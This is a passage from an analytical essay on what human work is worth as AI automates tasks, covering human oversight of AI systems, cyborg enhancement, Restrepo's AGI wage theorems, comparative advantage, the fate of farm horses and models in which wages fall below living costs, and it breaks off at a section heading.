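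A person who knows something the system doesn't can lose that advantage by sharing it. Once somebody tells the system about the broken leg, it can revise the prediction itself. The person then supplies facts instead of supervising, and a camera or a medical record might supply them more cheaply. People keep the advantage longer where others confide in them, or where they know something they can't put into words.

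Questions of value, such as whether to buy from a supplier that poisons a river, may have no right answer until people say what they want. Xu and colleagues argue that judging whether an AI acts as people intend requires human input, particularly in unfamiliar situations where it can't reliably work out what they want. But a machine can predict many people's preferences well enough for ordinary purposes, so nobody needs to ask them about every order. Asking is important when a wrong guess would matter or when people haven't made up their minds.

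Someone also has to answer for mistakes. A patient can sue a surgeon, and a medical board can take away the surgeon's licence. Such accountability can justify keeping a person who makes the team slightly less accurate, because that person has a strong reason to be careful and the injured have someone to hold responsible. This justification holds only if the person could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Ana would be in this position if she had only three seconds to approve each order.

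Many jobs require a person to be physically present. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) describes an AI system that directs the whole diagnosis and asks a physician only for the clinical steps that require a person. Between 97% and 98% of the steps it requested were useful for the diagnosis. The physician is indispensable to this system but no longer supervises anything, and would stop being indispensable if robots could examine patients.

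### Supervision as the main human job

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by making this control a growing part of their jobs. When industrial machines took over much of the manual work, people moved into operating and monitoring the machines. Narayanan and Kapoor predict a similar shift as AI takes over mental tasks, with people spending more of their work specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing how they do it. They point out that specifying a task can take a lot of effort, as anyone who has hired outside programmers knows.

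If overseeing means checking every answer, the experiments are evidence against this forecast. Physicians and radiologists have years of training, yet in several of the studies they were wrong at least as often as they were right when they overruled the machine. If the machine were better, it would be harder for them to be right more often than wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a much broader idea of oversight, which includes audits, limits on what a system may do and ways to shut it down. A person can stop a machine without being able to do its work. Suppose Ana no longer reads orders but can halt the purchasing system when something looks wrong. She halts it ten times a year, at a cost of $20,000 each time. Eight of these are false alarms, but the other two each prevent a loss of $200,000, so she saves the company $200,000 a year after the cost of the halts.

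The condition still applies here, but to the decision to halt the system instead of to each order. An AI auditor might catch the same two problems with only three false alarms, and it would save the company Ana's salary. Anthropic already leaves most of the monitoring of its agents to an automated system. So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast holds only if, at some level of oversight, people still do better than machines or insist on a human for other reasons.

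They expect such a level because they think the difficulty in most real work comes from missing knowledge and an unpredictable world, and that machines can leave people far behind in relatively few tasks, such as chess. The evidence on this is mixed. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI alone clearly beat people alone at making decisions, but the two performed about equally at creating things. These were mostly tasks that researchers could set and score, so the results provide little evidence about running a department for a year, where the hard part may be noticing that the task has changed.

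People are more likely to add something to a human–machine team by specifying what to do than by checking the work, because those who specify a goal help decide what counts as a right answer. This part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument bears most directly on whether human purposes prevail. But a few owners could specify the goals of a very large company, so the argument doesn't show that most people would have such a job or that it would pay well.

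Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to be wary of removing people, because systems that nobody oversees are more dangerous. A company will be wary if the failures cost it money. If the failures mostly harm other people, or if human checks make the product worse, it will keep its supervisors only because the law or its customers demand them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that part of their case is a recommendation that governments and companies treat AI as a technology people can and should control. Treating AI this way is partly a choice about which jobs to protect from competition.

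### Upgrading the person

A more radical way to join the machines is to enhance the person on the team, with implants that connect the brain to a computer or equipment that strengthens the body. The entrepreneur Elon Musk said in 2017 that people would have to become cyborgs to stay relevant.

A faster connection between person and machine helps only if the person's own thinking is not what slows the team down. Suppose Ana needs 60 seconds to read an order on her screen, 30 seconds to think about it and 10 seconds to type her decision. An implant that made reading and typing instantaneous would cut the time from 100 seconds to 30, so she could check more than three times as many orders. No faster connection could shorten the 30 seconds she spends thinking, so a machine that decides in one second would still have to wait for her.

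The biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human thought and behaviour run at about 10 bits per second, even in activities such as typing or playing video games, although the senses take in vastly more. If they are right, the bottleneck is mostly in the brain's processing, and a faster connection between brain and computer would not remove it.

A supervisor also needs more than speed. An implant that fed Ana the machine's suggestions might make her worse at checking its work, as happened to the online workers who saw Sonnet's answers. To be useful again, she would need an enhancement that improved her own judgement in the cases the machine gets wrong. Any circuit that could do this might work just as well without her.

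The sociologist Steve Fuller argues in *Technological Unemployment as a Test of the Added Value of Being Human* (2019) that people under capitalism have to keep proving the "added value" of their labour. He traces this to the economist David Ricardo's observation that people have devoted much of their creativity to replacing human labour, first with animals and then with machines. Fuller doubts the view, which he associates with followers of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, that humanity has a fixed essence no machine could match. He thinks humanity must be ready to redefine itself, and that cyborgs will be increasingly important to what counts as human.

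Redefining who counts as human doesn't change what each part of a cyborg contributes. Suppose Ana and her implant together get 970 out of 1,000 orders right, while the implant's software alone gets 980 right. A company that only wants correct orders does better with the software alone, even if we call the whole unit human and Ana may feel that the implant is part of her. Fuller's argument is stronger as a warning against assuming that any particular skill will stay beyond the ability of machines.

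John Danaher, a legal scholar at the University of Galway, treats a cyborg future as a choice. In the FUTURES Podcast interview *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he says that upgrading people to keep up with machines would "double down on the worst features" of today's economy. Workers who now compete over education would also have to compete over implants. He accepts that enhanced workers might gain bargaining power with employers, but thinks this depends on who gets the implants. On present evidence, he expects the typical enhanced worker to be someone in a warehouse wearing a powered frame, doing work that society values little.

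He also doubts that people can keep moving to the tasks machines haven't taken over. Preparing a person for work takes 20 to 30 years, and someone may train a machine for the same tasks sooner. But Danaher thinks people might be better off if they stopped competing for jobs altogether. He prefers exploring what bodies and senses could become, as the colour-blind artist Neil Harbisson did by having an antenna implanted in his skull to hear colours. Such experiments can be worth doing even if they don't make anyone more productive.

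His other option is a "virtual utopia", in which people find meaning in games and other activities that need not be economically useful. He thinks escaping paid work could be good for people, but he worries more about automating the rest of life. He says that handing a task to a machine cuts the link between what people do and what happens in the world. A game can give its players skill, company and a reason to get up in the morning, but their moves decide only the outcome of the game.

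## What human work is worth when machines can do all of it

Ana loses her place on the team once the purchasing system does better without her, provided the company can spare the computers to run it. Computers that check orders can't design pumps at the same time. If designing pumps earns more, the company might leave the orders to Ana even though the system would check them better. The value of her work then depends on what else the computers could be doing.

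In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses this idea to build a theory of what people would earn in an economy where machines can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. (He discloses that he has sat on an advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025.) His results are theorems, so anyone who rejects them has to say which assumption is wrong.

### The two premises

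Restrepo assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and he calls this knowledge AGI. For each kind of work, a number *α* gives the units of compute needed to replace one worker. *α* is infinite as long as nobody knows how a machine could do the work, and AGI has arrived when *α* is finite for every kind of work, from translating contracts to nursing. *α* may still be enormous, and if a kind of work takes too much compute, the knowledge of how to automate it will go unused.

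Restrepo counts the energy that machines use for physical work as part of compute. For work that seems to need a human touch, he argues that enough compute can make up for what a machine lacks. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he doubts that anyone would insist on a human. This is persuasive when people want a result, such as a cure, but less so when they care who does the work, as they do at a football match.

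He also assumes that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without limit. By the estimates he cites, all the world's computers together could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now, and the eventual ceiling could be as high as 10⁵⁴. A single human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, compute would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains. The press account *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the power of all human brains combined, which would mean there is no gap. The comparison is very rough, because a machine may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

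### Why machines take over all bottleneck work

An economy can grow without producing more of everything. Restrepo calls a kind of work a *bottleneck* if it must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding and housing people, science, deliveries and national defence. The amount of *supplementary* work can stay fixed, and its price still won't rise without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists. These are only illustrations, since which work is a bottleneck and which is supplementary depends on what people in the future will want.

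A small economy shows what happens to a bottleneck. It has 100 workers and needs two kinds of work, planning and building:

*output* = 2 × √(*planning* × *building*)

One unit of compute can do as much as one worker, but so far machines can only plan. With 10,000 units of compute, machines do the planning, all 100 people build, and output is 2 × √(10,000 × 100) = 2,000 (the 2 only keeps the numbers round). One more builder would add about 10 to output, so competing employers pay builders 10 each. One more unit of compute would add only about 0.1, because plans are already plentiful. If compute grew to a million units, a builder would be worth 100. Building is the bottleneck, so as long as only people can build, they get richer as compute grows.

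Then someone works out how machines can build. Moving one unit of compute from planning to building loses 0.1 and gains 10, so the owners of the computers move a lot of it, until a unit earns the same in both places.

Restrepo's general proof follows the same steps. Once compute can do all work, output grows without limit as compute does. Each bottleneck task must then either expand without limit, which a fixed number of people can't manage, or rise in price until machines can do it more cheaply. Either way, machines end up doing some of it, though people may keep doing it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

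### From a product to a sum

While machines could only plan, people and compute multiplied each other's contribution. Once machines can also build, a person who builds frees one unit of compute for something else. The 100 workers therefore count as 100 extra units of compute, bringing the total to 10,100. The economy puts half into planning and half into building, and output is 2 × √(5,050 × 5,050) = 10,100, the sum of compute and labour.

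Restrepo shows that the same thing happens in any economy that meets his assumptions, including *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles output. In the long run

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + Σ *CEU*(*s*) × *H*(*s*)) + *N*

*Y* is output, *Q* is the total amount of compute, and *A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*, and *CEU*(*s*), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute it would take to replace one of them in the most compute-intensive work they can do. Σ sums the compute needed to replace people across all the skills whose most compute-intensive work machines also do. *N* is the output of people with other skills, whose most compute-intensive work is supplementary and left to humans. *N* is always less than what the compute needed to replace these people would produce elsewhere, and it is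 zero if all work is a bottleneck.

In the small economy *A* is 1 and so is each worker's CEU. The table compares it before and after machines learn to build.

| | Machines only plan, 100 units of compute | Machines only plan, 10,000 units | Machines do both, 100 units | Machines do both, 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 10,100 |
| Wage | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Labour share | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 1% |
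| Fall in output if half the workers stop | 29% | 29% | 25% | about 0.5% |

When machines can do both kinds of work, 100 workers and 100 units of compute together produce 200 units of output, half of it from the workers. If 50 workers stop, output falls by 25%, to 150. With 10,000 units of compute, each worker still produces and earns 1 unit, but if 50 stop, output falls by only about 0.5%, from 10,100 to 10,050. Restrepo's title refers to this small loss. He writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

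Restrepo gets a similar result for science. In standard growth theory, technology can advance only as fast as the number of researchers grows, because ideas get harder to find. If machines can also do all the research, progress depends on compute instead. Suppose compute grows by 20% a year and the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find is 2. Output then grows by 20% × (1 + 1/2) = 30% a year, even if the population is shrinking. Restrepo finds that growth does not become infinite, but he assumes compute grows at a steady rate, so his model doesn't cover the case where the machines' research also makes compute grow faster.

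### Replicable but not worthless

Labour in the last column of the table is dispensable but not detrimental, since each person still adds 1. The model doesn't show whether a wage of 1 is enough to live on, so we can't tell from it whether the work is unviable. Restrepo rejects the word "redundant" and says AGI makes labour "replicable through costly computation". A worker's pay is the value of the compute they save, which stays above zero as long as compute has other uses.

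This ceiling also applies to pay for supplementary work. Suppose it takes 3 units of compute to replace a sign painter, and each unit could earn 1 elsewhere. If painters earned 4, owners of computers would start producing signs, so painters earn less than 3 as long as people still paint the signs. Restrepo argues that machines don't do this work because so many people already do it that its price is too low to be worth the compute. These jobs may be stable, but their pay doesn't grow with the economy.

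Lichtenberg presents this as a finding that most human work will escape automation, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated. He doesn't estimate how much work is supplementary, and if none of it is, machines will do some of every job.

He also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before any machines. The proof imagines a "no-AGI zone" where people produce everything the old way. One worker in every hundred moves there, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce. With constant returns, they produce one hundredth of what the old economy did. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so this loss must be at least as large as what the zone produces. The workers' current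 wages must therefore be at least what they could produce in the zone.

This result applies to total wages, not each worker's pay, so translators' pay could fall while nurses' pay rises by more. It also requires compute and skill to be the only scarce inputs. If a zone also needed farmland, it would have to bid against machine owners for it, which could push wages below the old level.

### Comparative advantage

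Economists often respond to fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose a machine can bake 10 loaves of bread or make 5 bottles of wine in an hour, while a person can bake 1 loaf or make 1 bottle. In the time the machine takes to make a bottle, it could bake 2 loaves, while the person could bake only 1 in the time they take to make a bottle. If a bottle trades for 1.5 loaves, the person can spend an hour making wine and trade it for 1.5 loaves instead of baking 1. The machine's owner gets a bottle for 1.5 loaves instead of giving up 2 to make it. Both are better off, even though the machine is faster at both tasks.

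Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any work for people. People keep the winemaking only while machines are scarce. In an hour, a hundred people can make 100 bottles of wine, and a million machines can bake 10 million loaves. In the slides for his paper, Restrepo asks what good a world would be with plenty of bread and no wine. The owners will set some machines to making wine as well. Ricardo's argument allows this, because it requires only that at least one side specialise, and a much bigger side can make both goods.

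It doesn't make wages rise either. Since a machine can always produce another bottle at a cost of 2 loaves, nobody will pay a person more than that for one. An hour of human work therefore earns 2 loaves whether there are a million machines or a billion. If a new machine makes 10 bottles an hour and still bakes 10 loaves, a bottle costs only 1 loaf, and the person's wage drops to 1 loaf. The person is still no worse off than someone working alone, which is all that comparative advantage guarantees. The no-AGI zone guarantees the same for workers as a group, but neither guarantee helps much if working alone would leave people hungry.

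### Two ways of getting there

Restrepo's wage formula describes where the economy ends up, but wages can take very different paths there, depending on whether the know-how or the compute comes first.

The difference appears when replacing a builder in the small economy takes 4 units of compute, while replacing a planner still takes 1. In what Restrepo calls a *compute-binding* transition, machines can do both jobs from the start, but there isn't enough compute for them to do all the work. With no compute, each worker earns 1. As compute grows to 100 units, machines gradually take over the planning, and planners become builders at the same wage. After that, builders become scarcer relative to plans and their wage rises, reaching 2 when compute reaches 400 units. Using machines to build then becomes just worthwhile, and the wage stays at 2 however much compute is added.

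In an *algorithm-binding* transition, compute is plentiful and discoveries take effect at once. Suppose machines learn to build only when there are already 10,000 units of compute and builders earn 10. On the day of the discovery, output jumps from 2,000 to 5,200 and the builders' wage drops to 2. They end up with the same wage as on the slower route, but many will have bought houses while they were earning 10.

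Restrepo proves more general versions of both stories. When compute is the limit, total wages never fall, although pay in a particular trade may fall temporarily as machines enter it. When know-how is the limit, wages can jump up or down, and the discovery that automates a group's last task always cuts that group's pay. The actual transition could mix the two. Restrepo thinks demand for AI in its most valuable uses, such as science, could keep compute scarce in the rest of the economy, which would make the change smoother.

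Lichtenberg thinks 2026 looks more like the jagged route, because people who do what machines can't are earning large premiums. Workers who build data centres in the United States earn about $81,800 a year on average, roughly 32% more than workers on other construction projects. That fits Restrepo's account of scarce builders. But a construction boom would raise builders' pay even if AI had taken nobody's job, so the premium is weak evidence that the transition has begun.

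### The objections in the published discussion

In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) accept that his conclusions follow from his assumptions but question several of the assumptions.

They doubt the premise that compute can replace all work, and give the example of athletes. People watch sport for human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute could replace a footballer. But they don't think this is a serious problem for the theory, because the economy can keep growing as long as machines can do enough kinds of work, even if some kinds stay human for ever.

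It could matter a lot to workers, though. If people always spent 5% of their income on human performances, the price of a performance would keep rising with income, and performing would be a bottleneck that machines could not take over. In the small economy with 10,000 units of compute and an output of about 10,000, performers would share about 500, five times what all 100 workers combined earn in Restrepo's version. If anyone could perform, people would move into the work until each earned about 5. If only two had the talent, they would each earn 250 and nobody else would benefit.

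Restrepo anticipates this point in his slides. He doubts that anything people value for cultural reasons can be a bottleneck, because human art and sport have to compete with AI entertainment and because cultures value different things. His example is Tom Brady, the American football star, who "would be a poor Colombian". He says that even an art everyone found infinitely valuable would support rising wages only for "a select few". This is a guess about tastes and doesn't follow from the model. If people came to insist on human teachers, nurses and waiters, many people could earn a living from that preference.

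Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns, an assumption that isn't part of either of Restrepo's two premises. Doubling the people and computers won't double output if production also needs rare earth minerals whose supply can't be doubled. As consumers get richer, they shift their spending towards things such as health care, education and entertainment rather than just buying more of everything. They may have enough of some goods, and want others only because their neighbours can't have them. Some people also want work itself, for the chance to create or learn, and would lose that if machines did it for them. These objections don't all favour workers. If minerals limit output, the owners of those minerals could gain at everyone else's expense.

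Their objection to the result about wages is stronger. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no compute at all, but workers today already live with a good deal of automation. In the example where discoveries set the pace, wages rise from 1 to 10 and then fall to 2. They end up higher than they began, as the theorem says, but workers who earned 10 lose most of their pay. Thompson and colleagues cite earlier research by Thompson and the economist David Autor, which found that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job. The theorem also assumes that workers are paid the value of what they add, and Thompson and colleagues argue that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay them less.

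Finally, they dispute the premise that compute grows without limit. The performance of ordinary computer chips rose by 52% a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4% a year from 2015 to 2018. Between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware was worth only a 45-fold increase. Most of the improvement came from spending more on computers, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. If machines remain too expensive for most jobs, nobody will have a reason to build enough of them, and compute could level off. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper at some of them for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

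This would postpone Restrepo's result, but could prevent it only if compute stopped growing early. The labour share falls to 1% once there are 100 units of compute for every unit that people supply. By the brain estimates that Restrepo cites, the world still has well under one unit of compute for each unit that people supply, so if compute levelled off at a thousand times today's amount, people would still be doing a large part of the world's work.

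### The tasks that machines master last

Other economists think a few tasks that are hard to automate could protect human work for a long time. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries where productivity grows fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those where it grows slowly, such as many services, tend to expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), arguing that growth may be limited "by what is essential and yet hard to improve".

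In one version of their model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, yet labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. Machines make whatever they produce so cheap that people can buy huge quantities of it and still spend most of their money on the few things that need human work. For example, AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers are everywhere, but American business investment in computers and software is only about 4% of national income.

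Restrepo's model contains the same force, which raised the builders' wage to 10 when only people could build. The two models differ in whether that situation ever ends. Restrepo's list of all kinds of work is long but finite, so machines eventually reach the last item. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually take over each particular task, but some tasks always remain. The dispute is therefore about Restrepo's first premise. Machines must at some point have learned all the bottleneck tasks, with no new ones appearing that only people can do. Being able to learn any given task is not enough. In earlier work with Daron Acemoglu, Restrepo suggested that people might invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. AGI as he now defines it would be able to do the new tasks too.

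Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*., estimate how much the remaining tasks could hold back growth. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction *s* of all spending, and everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

*σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is 0, it can't at all, and if *σ* is 1 or above, infinite output of one task makes total output infinite. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so if *σ* is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%).

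These numbers depend heavily on *σ*. At 0.5 the gain from cognitive work would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. History gives some support to a low value. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI won't create more land, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

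Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, the United States would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. That would mean growth came mostly from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. The estimate is shaky, because they asked ChatGPT how far each task had been automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement", and because the loss could be as low as 57% with a different *σ*.

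Who gets the income also depends on the last few tasks. If people must always do 5% of tasks, then with Jones and Tonetti's value of *σ*, infinite productivity in the other 95% raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, and in the long run all income goes to labour. If machines can do that 5% as well, all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

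Nobody may be able to tell from growth figures which of these futures is coming. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation continues at its past pace, and vary whether 3% of tasks stay human for ever. The growth paths look the same for about 75 years. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks must stay human. (Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy.)

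Some readers think even the faster simulation is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Past automation can't settle this, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks as broadly as AI systems do. The slow-task argument therefore gives more support to the claim that automation will take time than to the claim that some tasks will never be automated.

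Even if automation does stop short of some tasks, a high labour share would not necessarily mean that most people do well. Aghion and colleagues assume that any worker can move to any remaining task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may still do for decades include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Many people could learn one of the first three, but hardly anyone could earn a living from professional sport.

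## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Restrepo's result is that workers as a group earn at least what they did before there were machines, but it holds only if nothing except compute and skill is scarce. People also need land for food and housing. Machines need land too, as well as energy and metals, and their owners may be able to outbid workers for these. Workers could then be unable to afford food and shelter even if their pay never fell.

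### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. In it, he wrote that he had always thought labour-saving machines benefited every class, but now believed they were often "very injurious" to workers.

His main example is a capitalist who pays his men £13,000 a year. They produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, and the capitalist lives on the £2,000 difference. One year he has half the men build a machine. The other half produce only £7,500 of necessities, and after taking his usual £2,000 he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages. From then on, the machine and a smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, which covers the workers' wages and his £2,000. The capitalist is no worse off, but his wage bill has fallen by more than half and output has halved.

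This example depends on output falling, whereas the output of industrial countries has risen enormously. Ricardo thought inventions arrive gradually, and that owners would save part of their gains and hire people again. In another of his examples, workers lose even though output rises. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food he gives fifty of them could feed horses that would bring him a larger return. He buys the horses, and he can keep those fifty men only if his gain is large enough to feed them as well.

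The economist Nassau Senior was less worried. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), he accepted that a machine could lower wages if it consumed goods that workers would otherwise have consumed, and more of them than it produced. A loom consumes no food, so it is harmless by this test, but a data centre uses electricity that could have heated homes. However, a machine can pass the test and still harm workers. Ricardo's horses may well produce more food than they eat, but the fifty men still go hungry if they have nothing to offer in exchange for it.

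### What happened to the horses

Wassily Leontief, who won a Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important to production. He thought workers could follow the same course as farm horses, which became less important and were then replaced by tractors.

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals were left. Tractors' share of the pulling power on farms rose from 11% in 1920 to 97% in 1960, while total pulling power nearly quadrupled. The harvest per horse soared as horses disappeared, so by the usual measure the remaining horses had become much more productive. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) used the replacement of horses to question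 whether output per worker is a sensible measure of what workers contribute.

For a long time, new machines created work for horses. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the website LessWrong, reports that the railway reduced the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in 1830 to one in 1833. A coach owner had predicted "annihilation", which proved true of coaches but not of horses, because horses still had to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine later took over these short journeys too.

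The essay also explains why comparative advantage didn't save the horse. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day, and a tractor can either plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A horse that ploughs an acre frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that haulage is worth less than the cost of keeping the horse, the farmer does better without it. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it, but this only slowed the horse's decline. Replying to a reader, the essay's author adds that horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, which tractors did not make cheaper. AI could lower the cost of nearly everything people need, so the comparison with horses may overstate the cost of people's upkeep.

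The comparison with horses is also misleading because people can retrain, as long as some other job is still beyond machines or too expensive to automate. Horses also couldn't vote, and they owned none of the 93 million acres of cropland it took to feed America's horses and mules in 1915. People who own land or other assets can live on the income from them, and voters can tax machines to help cover people's living costs.

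Leontief's forecast has done badly so far. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has generally stayed far below that since. Westlake (2014), in *Our Work Here Is Done*, lists Leontief's fears with those of the Luddites among those that had not come true. This record is some evidence against the next such forecast, but weaker evidence than it seems, because the coach owner's fear for horses would have looked just as unfounded in 1900, before motor vehicles replaced them.

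### The argument from scarce resources

The argument that people could end up like the horses has four steps:

1. Nobody pays a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.
2. That cost falls as machines improve.
3. As machines multiply, their owners bid up the price of land, energy and materials.
4. So the most that a worker can earn may fall below the cost of food and shelter.

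Suppose the pump company keeps Ana because the machine that could replace her is still expensive. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Per year | Now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a machine that does Ana's work | $80,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Her housing and food | $15,000 | $22,000 | $35,000 |
| Everything else she needs | $15,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Total she needs | $30,000 | $31,000 | $40,000 |

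For the first ten years, falling prices for goods almost offset the rising cost of land. After twenty years, the company will pay Ana at most $30,000. That would have covered her living costs at the start, but it is now $10,000 too little, even though she does her work as well as ever and the company still wants it done.

Machines use land and energy too, so higher rents would also raise the cost of replacing Ana, but this protects her only if the machine uses about as much as she does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hectare of farmland feeds five people, while the same hectare covered in solar panels powers machines that do the work of fifty. Solar panels do capture far more of the sun's energy than crops do. If land were the only cost of both, a worker could earn at most a fiftieth of a hectare's rent, but food would cost a fifth of it. The wage would buy a tenth of the food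 the worker needs, whatever the rent. Whether wages cover the cost of living therefore depends mostly on how much work machines can do with a hectare compared with how many people it could feed.

### Models in which wages rise and then collapse

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a model in which computers first raise wages and later lower them. Each job makes the others more valuable, so while computers do only a few jobs, they raise the pay of everyone who does the rest. Once they are cheap enough to replace people in most jobs, the wage follows the price of a computer:

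*wage* = *P* × (*i* + *d*)

The yearly wage is *P*(*i* + *d*), where *P* is the price of a machine that can replace one worker, *i* is the interest rate and *d* is the yearly rate at which *P* falls. The machine's owner has to earn this much to cover the interest on its price and its loss in value. Suppose the machine costs $200,000, interest is 5% and the price halves every two years, which is a rate of about 35%. The wage is then $200,000 × 0.40 = $80,000. Two years later it is $40,000, and within three years it is below the $30,000 the worker needs to live on.

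Hanson writes that wages "might well fall below human subsistence levels" if machines cost less to keep. Restrepo's floor under total wages doesn't apply because Hanson assumes decreasing returns to scale, as there would be if land were scarce. His model leaves out the cost of running machines after purchase, so it probably exaggerates how far wages can fall. With his example figures, growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and people as a whole can still get richer if they keep a constant share of the capital.

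Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. When machines learn a new task, the workers who did it crowd into the tasks that remain, which lowers wages. When investors build more machines, those remaining tasks become more valuable, which raises them. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine does, as long as

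*K*/*L* > *Φ*/(1 − *Φ*)

*K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers and *Φ* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Each machine can do one worker's share of any task it has learned. If there are as many machines as workers, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. If there are ten machines per worker, this happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

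Wages can fall very suddenly. In one of their examples, there are ten machines per worker, and more of one task can hardly make up for less of another. If the wage without automation is 1, their formula gives a wage of 2.4 when machines can do half of all tasks, 6.8 when they can do 82%, and 1 again when they can do 91%. Until machines could do about four-fifths of tasks, workers would have every reason to think that automation was good for them.

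Korinek and Suh also simulate wages over time. If machines can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before full automation. If it takes five years, wages collapse in about the third year. In another simulation, machines learn many tasks quickly, but a long tail of tasks still requires people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines to make workers scarce again. Workers would need savings or help to get through those years, and couldn't know in advance whether wages would recover.

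None of these simulations includes the price of food. When wages collapse in them, a worker earns only what a machine earns, which could be plenty or very little. The outlook is worse in a version where production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. If owners of the fixed resource receive 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even though some tasks are never automated. This is because the shortage of the fixed resource holds back investment, so automation outpaces it.

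Their formulas for this version also imply something about what the wage can buy. Suppose labour has lost its scarcity, and the combined number of machines and workers then grows a thousandfold on the same land. The wage falls by about half when measured in goods in general. But the price of land has risen so much that the same wage buys only a thousandth as much of it as before. (In Korinek and Suh's model, savers would stop adding machines at some point, because the return on a machine falls along with the wage.)

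Korinek and Suh find one way wage growth could restart: if machines also do research, technology improves faster and raises every kind of income. But if better technology raises wages and land rents in the same proportion, workers can afford no more land than before. They benefit if the technology lets them live on less land, for example by growing more food per hectare. Korinek and Suh expect that fixed resources would eventually hold back research and production as well, but they don't model automated research and fixed resources together.

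### Whether machines make more room

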